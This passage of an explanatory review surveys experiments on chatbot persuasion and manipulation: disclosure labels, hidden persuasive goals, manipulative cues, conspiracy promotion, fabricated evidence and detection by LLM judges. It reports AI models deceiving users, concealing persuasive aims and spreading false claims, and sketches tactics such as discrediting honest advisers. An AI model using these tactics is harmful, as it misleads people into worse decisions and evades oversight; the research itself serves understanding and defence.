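Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI system. The week before this took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this kind of disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

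One group saw no disclosure. Before the conversation, a second group saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content and a statement that the conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

For the third group, the card also said that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and quoted part of its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. The banner in the chat also mentioned the instruction to change people's opinions. The server running the chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure.

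Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by only 6.3 points with the disclosure of intent. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points as negligible, and the AI label's effect fell below that threshold. After adjusting for initial attitudes and policy, they estimated that disclosing the intent as well as the AI reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, with an uncertainty range of 4.4 to 9.3. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

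#### Why only one of them worked

The AI label failed even though 98 per cent of those who saw it remembered it. They learned little from it, since 98 or 99 per cent of participants in every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Even among those who had seen no label, 29.5 per cent remembered one.

Even if people had not already known they were talking to an AI, the AI label would not have shown them how the chatbot chose its evidence, because an AI can be either an impartial adviser or an advocate. The disclosure of intent showed which it was. People who saw this disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge than those who saw only the AI label. They also counter-argued more, by 0.49 points, and agreed more strongly that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them.

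They did not become significantly angrier, and average anger was between 1.7 and 1.9 out of 7 in all three groups. In Dillard and Shen's model, reactance includes anger as well as counter-arguing, so this looks more like people calmly discounting an advocate than like reactance. The order of events is uncertain because the researchers measured counter-arguing and anger only after measuring people's opinions.

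The people who saw no disclosure of intent still knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, and could have worked out that it wanted to persuade them. Even so, stating the intent explicitly had a large effect. Naming a sponsor may therefore have less effect than stating plainly what the sponsor has told the chatbot to do, but the experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered. The quoted instruction to conceal the goal may have been the most damaging part.

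The disclosure also reduced support for the campaign's methods and increased support for penalties against it. This reaction gives an operator another reason not to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that an operator could also disclose a false purpose, so they want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit.

#### What the halved effect is worth

A smaller effect is an improvement only if the chatbot's arguments deserved less weight. The chatbot mainly presented evidence, which is rational persuasion if the evidence is accurate and fairly chosen. People who discount everything an advocate says will also reject some sound evidence. The experiment did not measure whether participants ended up better informed.

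The size of the effect outside the experiment is also uncertain. Participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, but real voters might leave as soon as they saw the disclosure, which would make it more protective. However, people might stop noticing the disclosure if they saw it every day. The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier study had found strong persuasion, although the disclosure worked for the less persuadable half of those policies too.

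### Why labels on products did less

In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Chance could have hidden some reduction, but probably not one large enough to halve the persuasive chatbot's advantage over ordinary search. That would have required a drop of about 19 percentage points, and the margin of error allowed for 15 at most.

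The two disclosures differed in content. The labels and the warning told participants that the chatbot would promote some books but did not show them its instructions.

Whether people can act on the information may matter more. Someone who distrusts a campaign's chatbot can keep the opinion she had before the conversation, but someone choosing a book has no earlier choice to return to. She has no way to discount the advice even though she has a reason to, like the writers who were warned about a biased assistant.

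The difference does not seem to come from people defending strongly held political views. Participants in the policy experiment rated their issue's importance at only about 43 out of 100, and the disclosure's effect did not vary significantly with their prior support for the policy.

Part of the difference may arise because people who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion are reluctant to report that it did. In the book experiment, participants expected to receive the book they chose, so their choices were harder to adjust for appearances. A stronger test of disclosing intent would measure behaviour, such as donating or signing a petition, or ask people for their opinions again weeks later.

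### Arguing less with a machine

Knowing that a partner is an AI can even weaken resistance. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases, the replies came from a language model instructed to persuade participants of the opposite of their initial view. Those told they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded.

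Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many described its position as fixed or thought it could not truly hold an opinion. People often argue back to change the other person's mind, and in doing so they rehearse their own reasons. If they don't expect to persuade a machine, they skip this step and think of fewer objections. Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how much this matters.

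People may also be less suspicious of a machine's motives. According to Stanford University (2025), research by Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to messages that opposed their views when the messages were labelled as coming from AI, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading than a person. A campaign that uses a chatbot could benefit from this impression even if it disclosed the AI, although the campaign would be just as intent on persuading them.

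Other experiments did not find that people yield more to a supposed AI. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a model use facts and evidence to argue against the conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs of 955 people. The model was about as persuasive when people thought it was a human as when they thought it was an AI. The only sign of a difference in behaviour reported in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* is that people who thought they were talking to an AI wrote slightly simpler and less varied messages.

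A plausible but untested explanation for the conflicting results is that the topics differed. On a question of taste, people have mainly their own reasons to counter the chatbot with, so it matters whether they think of them. When a model gives specific evidence against a conspiracy theory, most people know few facts they could reply with, whether they believe the writer is a human or an AI.

An earlier debate experiment gives weaker support to Tomaino. Reason magazine reports that participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view. The researchers speculated that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But participants judged for themselves whether their opponent was an AI, and a very well-informed opponent may have seemed both more persuasive and more like an AI.

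This is consistent with the failure of the AI label in the policy experiment. Almost all participants already knew that their partner was an AI, so any tendency to argue less with a machine would have affected all the groups alike.

### Softening the message

Politeness may reduce reactance by leaving people free to refuse. In *Polite But Boring* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 Americans imagined that they were about to do something unwise or antisocial, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure, or watering the garden with a hosepipe when they should save water. Each participant typed their plan to a chatbot in two such scenarios, and GPT-4o replied in one of three styles.

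The *direct* chatbot told the person what not to do and what to do instead. The *polite* one suggested the alternative, for example by asking whether they had considered it. The *leaky* chatbot pretended to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, as in "splurging on a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase". Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales.

| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Surprise | Persuasiveness |
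|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 3.44 |
| Leaky | 2.39 | 2.83 | 2.52 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot aroused the least anger and seemed the most persuasive, although some participants found it boring. The leaky chatbot threatened people's freedom as much as the direct one did. Pretending to be spontaneous did not disguise the criticism, but it made the chatbot seem more human and amusing, and people rated it somewhat more persuasive than the direct one.

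People may have found the polite replies more persuasive partly because those replies gave reasons. In the examples that Cox and colleagues print, the polite replies include reasons, such as that vegetables could be healthier or that a bus produces less carbon, while the direct replies include none. The study also measured how persuasive people thought a message was in an imaginary situation, not whether it changed their behaviour.

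A system can also make a firm request and add that the person is free to refuse. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which such a statement made requests seem less threatening and got more compliance than either direct or polite wording. *Reducing Psychological Reactance to Health Promotion Messages* (Richards, Bessarabova and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 394 people in which reminders of their autonomy reduced reactance to a forceful appeal equally well whether they came before or after it.

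Politeness alone is not manipulation. If the chatbot gives Elena accurate figures and adds that the choice is hers, the reminder is true and makes the advice easier to consider. The reminder becomes part of a manipulation when it makes her feel free while the chatbot restricts her choice, for example by hiding the competitor's account. She is then less likely to look for a restriction because the conversation has felt relaxed.

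### Turning resistance against someone else

Suppose an independent adviser tells Elena to keep her €10,000 where she can reach it. The bank's chatbot might reply, "It's your money. Don't let anyone tell you what to do with it." Without disputing the advice or questioning the adviser's competence, the chatbot has presented the advice as a threat to her freedom and made buying the bond a way to assert her independence. Because the chatbot appears to be on her side, she resists the adviser rather than the chatbot.

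Research supports parts of this mechanism. Rosenberg and colleagues cite evidence that people oppose a position more when they perceive a strong intent to persuade, and that they relieve reactance by disparaging its source. People can also feel reactance on behalf of others, though their physical response is slower than it is to a direct threat. A chatbot might exploit this by describing how an authority bullies "ordinary savers".

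Researchers do not seem to have tested whether an AI system can create this reaction to an honest expert. The policy experiment hints that it could, because a third party greatly weakened a persuader by exposing its intent. The researchers' disclosure was true, but if a chatbot made a similar false claim about Elena's adviser, she might discount sound advice in the same way, and she would have no card showing the adviser's actual instructions. However, people may not believe such a claim from a chatbot with an interest of its own.

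#### Reverse psychology

Discover's *Finding the Right Messaging* describes reverse psychology as deliberately provoking reactance. The bank's chatbot might tell Elena that she had better not buy the bond, to try to make her insist on buying it. This works only if her reaction is strong enough to reverse the message's effect. If it only weakens that effect, she will still be less inclined to buy than before.

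Such reversals do occur. In a 1991 study by Bensley and Wu, forceful messages against drinking led students to drink more than mild ones did. Some psychotherapists have tried to use reactance on purpose through "paradoxical interventions", in which they encourage the symptom a patient wants to lose, but Rosenberg and colleagues describe the findings as inconsistent.

The small average effects of forceful language also suggest that reactance is a weak defence. In the policy experiment, people who read that the chatbot was under instructions to change their minds still moved 6.3 points towards its position on average. That chatbot relied on evidence and did not give orders, so a ruder one might have provoked more defiance. Anger is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Users who were angry at a companion app's manipulative goodbye still stayed to send more messages.

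Even if the tactic worked on Elena, reactance might not be the reason. "This bond is really for experienced savers" also makes the bond sound exclusive and gives her a reason to prove that she qualifies. An experiment to isolate reactance would need to compare a prohibition with an equally flattering description that leaves people free to buy.

An operator would also lose the customers who took the discouragement at face value, so reverse psychology would be worthwhile only if the chatbot could identify contrary people. Questionnaires that measure a general tendency to reactance are poor at this, and critics argue that they may just measure mood. A chatbot with months of someone's conversations might do better, but that is speculation.

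## Whether manipulative tactics work in experiments

Suppose the bank wants its chatbot to sell more bonds. It could instruct the chatbot to frighten customers, make them feel guilty and disparage independent advice. Or it could instruct the chatbot to secretly favour the bond without lying. The largest experiment on this question suggests that the first instruction would make the chatbot much more manipulative than the second would, but only slightly more persuasive, if at all.

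### The same hidden goal with and without tactics

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, investment and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

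- With *tactics*, the Google model Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues.
- With *goal only*, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- With *cards*, participants turned over cards that mostly favoured one side, and did not talk to a model.

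The researchers measured belief change in two ways. People who started out neutral or on the model's side counted as *strengthened* if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People who started on the other side counted as *flipped* if they crossed the midpoint. Participants could then act on their views for free by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. After that, they could donate part of their bonus to a campaign, stake it on their investment strategy or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The campaigns and products were fictitious, which the researchers told participants afterwards.

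| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
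| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: bought trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

An LLM judge found manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a hidden goal. These rates are approximate, because the judge correctly classified 95 per cent of clear examples but only 57 per cent of deliberately difficult ones. They still show that a hidden goal is enough to produce some manipulation, even without instructions to manipulate.

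The outcomes changed much less. The two versions of the model differed significantly on only three of the twelve measures: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where no outcome differed significantly. One version used cues in more than three times as many of these replies as the other, yet it flipped 49 per cent of its opponents, compared with 46 per cent. Propensity (how often a model uses manipulative cues) is therefore a poor guide to efficacy (how many minds it changes).

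The tactics may still have helped a little. The version with tactics did better than the goal-only version on all twelve measures, though often by less than a point. This pattern fits a small benefit that single comparisons could not detect, although the measures overlap because the same people contributed to several of them. For flipped policy views, the margin of error runs from about 3 points in favour of the goal-only version to about 10 points in favour of tactics.

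The largest gap, in flipped health preferences, may instead have arisen because instructions to use emotional tactics made a dull adviser livelier. Participants rated the goal-only health adviser 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 3.3 for the version with tactics and more than 4 for both versions in the other two domains. The goal-only health adviser also strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

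The comparison with cards also needs care because a chatbot, unlike a card, can answer questions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. Some of the model's advantage over the cards therefore probably comes from conversation itself and would exist even if the model had no hidden goal. A neutral chatbot would have been a useful fourth condition.

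Results from one country or subject did not carry over to another. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to act on their views even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Testing only in English-speaking Western countries could therefore miss effects elsewhere, and measuring only beliefs could miss effects on behaviour.

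### Which tactics went with success

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed their minds more often in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning a group and casting doubt on the person's environment were associated with more belief change. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common cues, so two of the three cues the model used most were associated with less change. If those two really are ineffective, this would help explain why so many extra cues had so little effect.

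The correlations cannot establish that, for two reasons. The first is that some of them could be due to chance. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, one or two would look significant even if no cue were related to any outcome. The researchers did not correct for this because they were exploring the data for possible leads.

A correction would not solve the other problem, which is that the model chose when to use each cue. It may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Suppose 100 of the bank's customers are easy to persuade and 100 are stubborn. Frightening them raises the chance of a sale from 60 to 70 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 30 per cent in the second. The chatbot frightens 10 of the easy customers and 60 of the stubborn ones. It then sells to 25 of the 70 people it frightened, or 36 per cent,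 and to 62 of the other 130, or 48 per cent. Fear therefore appears to reduce sales, even though it increases them in both groups.

The positive correlations could instead overstate the tactics' effect. Someone who complains about newspapers invites the chatbot to agree that newspapers are unreliable, and may have been ready to change their mind whatever the chatbot said.

Researchers have to assign a tactic at random to find out whether it works. De Freitas and colleagues did this with the companion app's five manipulative goodbyes, and all five kept people in the conversation longer. This does not conflict with the finding on policy opinions, because delaying someone's departure by a minute is easier than changing their opinion of a policy.

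### A simple aim against a list of techniques

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion as the comparison by Akbulut and colleagues. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist or responding to an emotional problem with self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot and rated them again.

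One chatbot tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a harmful option. A third had the same aim and a set of techniques from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful option: purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and techniques | 59.6% | 41.5% |

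The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, with 35.8 per cent for the helpful chatbot and 62.3 per cent for the one with only a hidden aim. On either set of figures, essentially all of the harm came from the hidden aim, and the techniques added nothing.

Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that manipulation needs no special expertise is plausible, but their experiment was too small to show that the techniques were useless. By a rough calculation, the third chatbot could have been anywhere from about 15 points less effective to 10 points more effective than the second at steering purchases. In participants' ratings, the techniques made the harmful option more attractive for purchases but less attractive for emotional problems.

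The third chatbot mostly used the pleasant techniques on its list. It tried to make people feel good in 30 per cent of its replies about purchases and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems, but used guilt trips in only 2 and 5 per cent, so we can learn little about guilt from the result. Elaborate methods may make people suspicious, since 29 per cent of the people who discussed purchases with this chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent for the simpler one. The researchers had not asked about motives, so more people may have had suspicions.

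Both experiments suggest that an operator gets most of the effect by giving the model a hidden goal. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is a partial exception, because the openly pushy chatbot sold far more than the subtle one. The pushy chatbot mainly praised one book and raised caveats about the others, which gave people apparent reasons to choose it. Appeals to guilt and fear give people no reason to prefer one policy or fund to another.

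### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google uses experiments of this kind to decide whether its models need extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the company's safety framework that September. The framework uses "critical capability levels", which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines as levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings.

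Google DeepMind (2026) calls this threshold exploratory and describes its manipulation tests as the foundation for assessing models such as Gemini 3 Pro. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that the threshold remained in version 3.1 of the framework, published on 17 April 2026. In October, the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assessed a new model under the framework.

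The threshold depends on whether manipulation works. A model that guilt-tripped every user but changed nobody's mind would not reach it, although it would do process harm in every conversation under the definition that Akbulut and colleagues use. The framework, like the *International AI Safety Report*, treats manipulation as a form of misuse.

The stakes in these experiments are also far below the threshold, because researchers cannot ethically cause severe harm. They must infer how a model might affect someone's life savings from what people did with a bonus of a few dollars. The large differences between the finance and health results make that inference harder, since a model could be dangerous in one field and ineffective in another.

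### Arguing for a false conclusion

Among manipulative methods, lying seems to matter more than appealing to guilt or fear, at least when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

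The first of the four studies used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. The second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared newer models that had explicit permission to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale for every model except GPT-5.2.

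| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

In the first two studies, the chatbot was about as good at spreading a theory as at refuting it. Participants in both studies rated the two versions as about equally unbiased, so they did not seem to notice the difference in honesty. Large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. In the first study, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

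The safeguards on the standard GPT-4o made almost no difference, because it complied in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory. When told to do the same, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14 points. The three models from other companies complied.

#### What the instruction to be accurate did

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting theories by almost two-thirds but barely affected its success at refuting them. In 15 per cent of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, the model looked for accurate evidence and then stopped advocating the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. In the rest, it still argued for the theory, but with only 64 per cent of the effect it had without the instruction. By a simple calculation, these weaker arguments account for somewhat more than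 half of the total reduction, and the model's changes of side account for the rest.

The weaker arguments still worked to some extent, because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, it might cite real government secrecy about one programme to make an unrelated plot seem likely. Instructions to avoid false claims do not prevent this, and a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find nothing wrong.

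The second and third studies had separately recruited participants, so the comparison between them is not randomised, but the size of the drop makes chance an unlikely explanation. A determined operator would leave the instruction out, so it protects people only if the developer trains the model to behave the same way without it.

#### Corrections

After the chatbot promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Belief also ended below its starting level in the second study.

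These were nearly ideal conditions for a correction. It came immediately, from a chatbot that had access to exactly what the first one had said. Outside an experiment, a manipulated person may never learn that anything needs correcting. The participants had also been unsure about the theory to begin with, and committed believers might resist correction.

A chatbot can apparently make someone believe a theory without making them willing to defend it in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbots argued against a theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

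### What a large number of facts achieves

In political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) directly compared appeals to facts with psychological techniques. They had 19 models argue about 707 issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions. The simplest was "Be as persuasive as you can". Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions about the person's own experiences.

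The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction. Their weak results fit the finding that emotional tactics add little, though these techniques are not necessarily manipulative. Adapting the message to personal information about the user added less than half a point.

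Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply to the user. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

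Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive options would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average system they tested made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent, or fewer than one, were inaccurate.

#### Whether the falsehoods help

The errors may be a by-product of trying to say more. To test this, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information. It did not become more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. There is better evidence in a comparison of all the conditions, where those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive for a given total number of claims.

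This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where the instruction to be accurate made a large difference. The difference in topic probably explains this. Most political questions have real evidence on both sides, so a model can usually find enough true claims to argue either one, but it would soon run out of true claims to support the idea that the Earth is flat.

#### Against expert persuaders

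The number of claims also helps explain why AI now persuades better than professional persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

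The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did. The figure was 8.3 points for the debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. After the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, their figure was 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction made the AI about 4 points less persuasive. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have lowered its persuasiveness by 7.5 points, so additional claims probably matter less once there are already many. The restriction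 also made people feel less understood, which may explain some of the 4-point drop.

In a separate test with real money, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a canvasser who had worked for a firm that fundraised for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

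These figures cannot be compared directly with those from Akbulut and colleagues, who measured how many people crossed a threshold and used readers of one-sided cards as the comparison group. But an operator choosing between the two approaches would have good reason to tell its model to supply more facts before telling it to add guilt and fear.

### Whether a flood of partly false facts is manipulation

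Arguing from evidence is rational persuasion only if the evidence is trustworthy and open to examination. If nearly a third of the claims in a conversation are inaccurate, the evidence is not trustworthy. The conversation also misrepresents information in a way likely to make decisions worse, so it meets El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, even if the model did not plan to mislead anyone and had only run out of accurate claims.

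A friend who misremembers an interest rate has not manipulated Elena, because the mistake is honest. Operators, however, can know in advance that pressing a model for more facts will produce more false ones. An operator who does so anyway because it persuades more people fits Klenk's description of the indifferent manipulator.

If all the facts are true, whether the chatbot is manipulating Elena depends on whether she can examine them. It made 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or about one every 23 seconds. She could not check them at that pace and would have trouble even remembering them. A good lecture may be just as dense, but she can take notes, read the sources and decide a week later. Presenting the same facts is much closer to manipulation if the chatbot asks her to buy the bond at the end of the conversation.

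Whether persuading people with a large number of claims is manipulative depends partly on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data on the expert persuaders cannot separate. Each claim might add some weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases people are responding to reasons. But people might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. A system that relied on this would be exploiting a mental shortcut, even if every claim were true.

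Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied. People were therefore not filtering out the falsehoods, so the accuracy of the conversation depends entirely on whoever built and instructed the system.

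Giving someone a large number of facts is therefore rational persuasion when the facts are accurate and fairly chosen and the person has the time and means to check them. It is manipulation when many of the facts are false, or when true ones are selected to support a conclusion that the full evidence does not. The eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues count would detect little of this kind of manipulation. A chatbot could give Elena thirty confident figures about the bond, nine of them wrong, without appealing to guilt or fear, disparaging anyone or inventing a deadline.

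## How manipulation can be detected

A regulator who suspects that the bank's chatbot manipulates customers could read its replies or estimate how far they change customers' minds. The bank's app could warn Elena of possible manipulation while she is chatting. An auditor could also change which product the chatbot's instructions favour and see whether its advice changes.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Main weakness |
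|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | The chatbot's replies | A label for each tactic | Misses omissions and hidden aims |
| Predicting the effect | The conversation and the person's earlier opinion | An estimated change of belief | Large errors, and good arguments change beliefs too |
| Warning the user | A detector that works during the conversation | A notice to the user | Only as good as the detector |
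| Randomised audit | Control over the chatbot's instructions | The effect of an objective on the advice | Many trials and the operator's cooperation |

### Reading the text

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, usually after learning from many examples that people have labelled. An LLM judge can do the same job with written definitions and a few examples. It takes in a chatbot's reply, often with the conversation so far, and marks each manipulation tactic as present or absent.

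Researchers validate a judge by comparing its labels with people's. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge on clear examples that two to five professors had labelled, and it reached 94 per cent recall and 93 per cent precision. It did little better than chance on difficult examples, but the researchers had chosen these from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had included no obviously innocent ones. Its accuracy on ordinary text is probably between these two results.

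Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If a judge and a person each flag 10 per cent of replies at random, they will agree on 82 per cent, mostly because both leave most replies unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the judge and the person in this example agreed on 90 per cent of replies, kappa would be (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44.

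In a pilot for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers labelled 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. An LLM classifier's agreement with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, barely better than chance. Detection is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as a tactic, so a classifier has no settled answer to match.

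#### How much the judge matters

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, used LLM judges to compare 14 models from 2024 or earlier. They wrote 660 prompts to elicit six "dark patterns", a term for designs that steer users against their intentions:

- *Brand bias* means favouring the developer's own products.
- *User retention* means fostering a sense of friendship with the user.
- *Sycophancy* means reinforcing the user's beliefs dishonestly.
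- *Anthropomorphism* means presenting the chatbot as a person.
- *Harmful generation* means complying with a harmful request.
- *Sneaking* means changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted summarised or rephrased.

The paper reports dark patterns in an average of 48 per cent of replies, ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o judged the replies for these figures. Two other judges found fewer dark patterns in the same replies.

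| Judge | All categories | Sneaking | User retention | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 49% | 49% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 66% | 73% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 79% | 77% | 13% |

Three people also labelled 1,680 of the replies. A rough calculation from the paper's agreement statistics puts their average flagging rate at about 35 per cent, much closer to Claude's figure than to GPT-4o's. They found sneaking in slightly more than half of the replies, but none of them agreed with about a third of GPT-4o's flags for sneaking.

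The judges agreed more on which models were worst. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average with all three, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest or tied for it. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing models even if its rates are wrong. Judges may still favour related models. The Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did.

The prompts were adversarial, so these rates don't measure how often the models manipulate people in ordinary use. In one prompt, a user who'd had a terrible day wanted a friend to talk to, so a warm reply could count as user retention. In another, the user asked for an essay in favour of starvation diets. Writing it may do harm, but it doesn't manipulate the user. The test also covers only single replies, so it misses tactics that develop over a conversation.

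#### Simulated users

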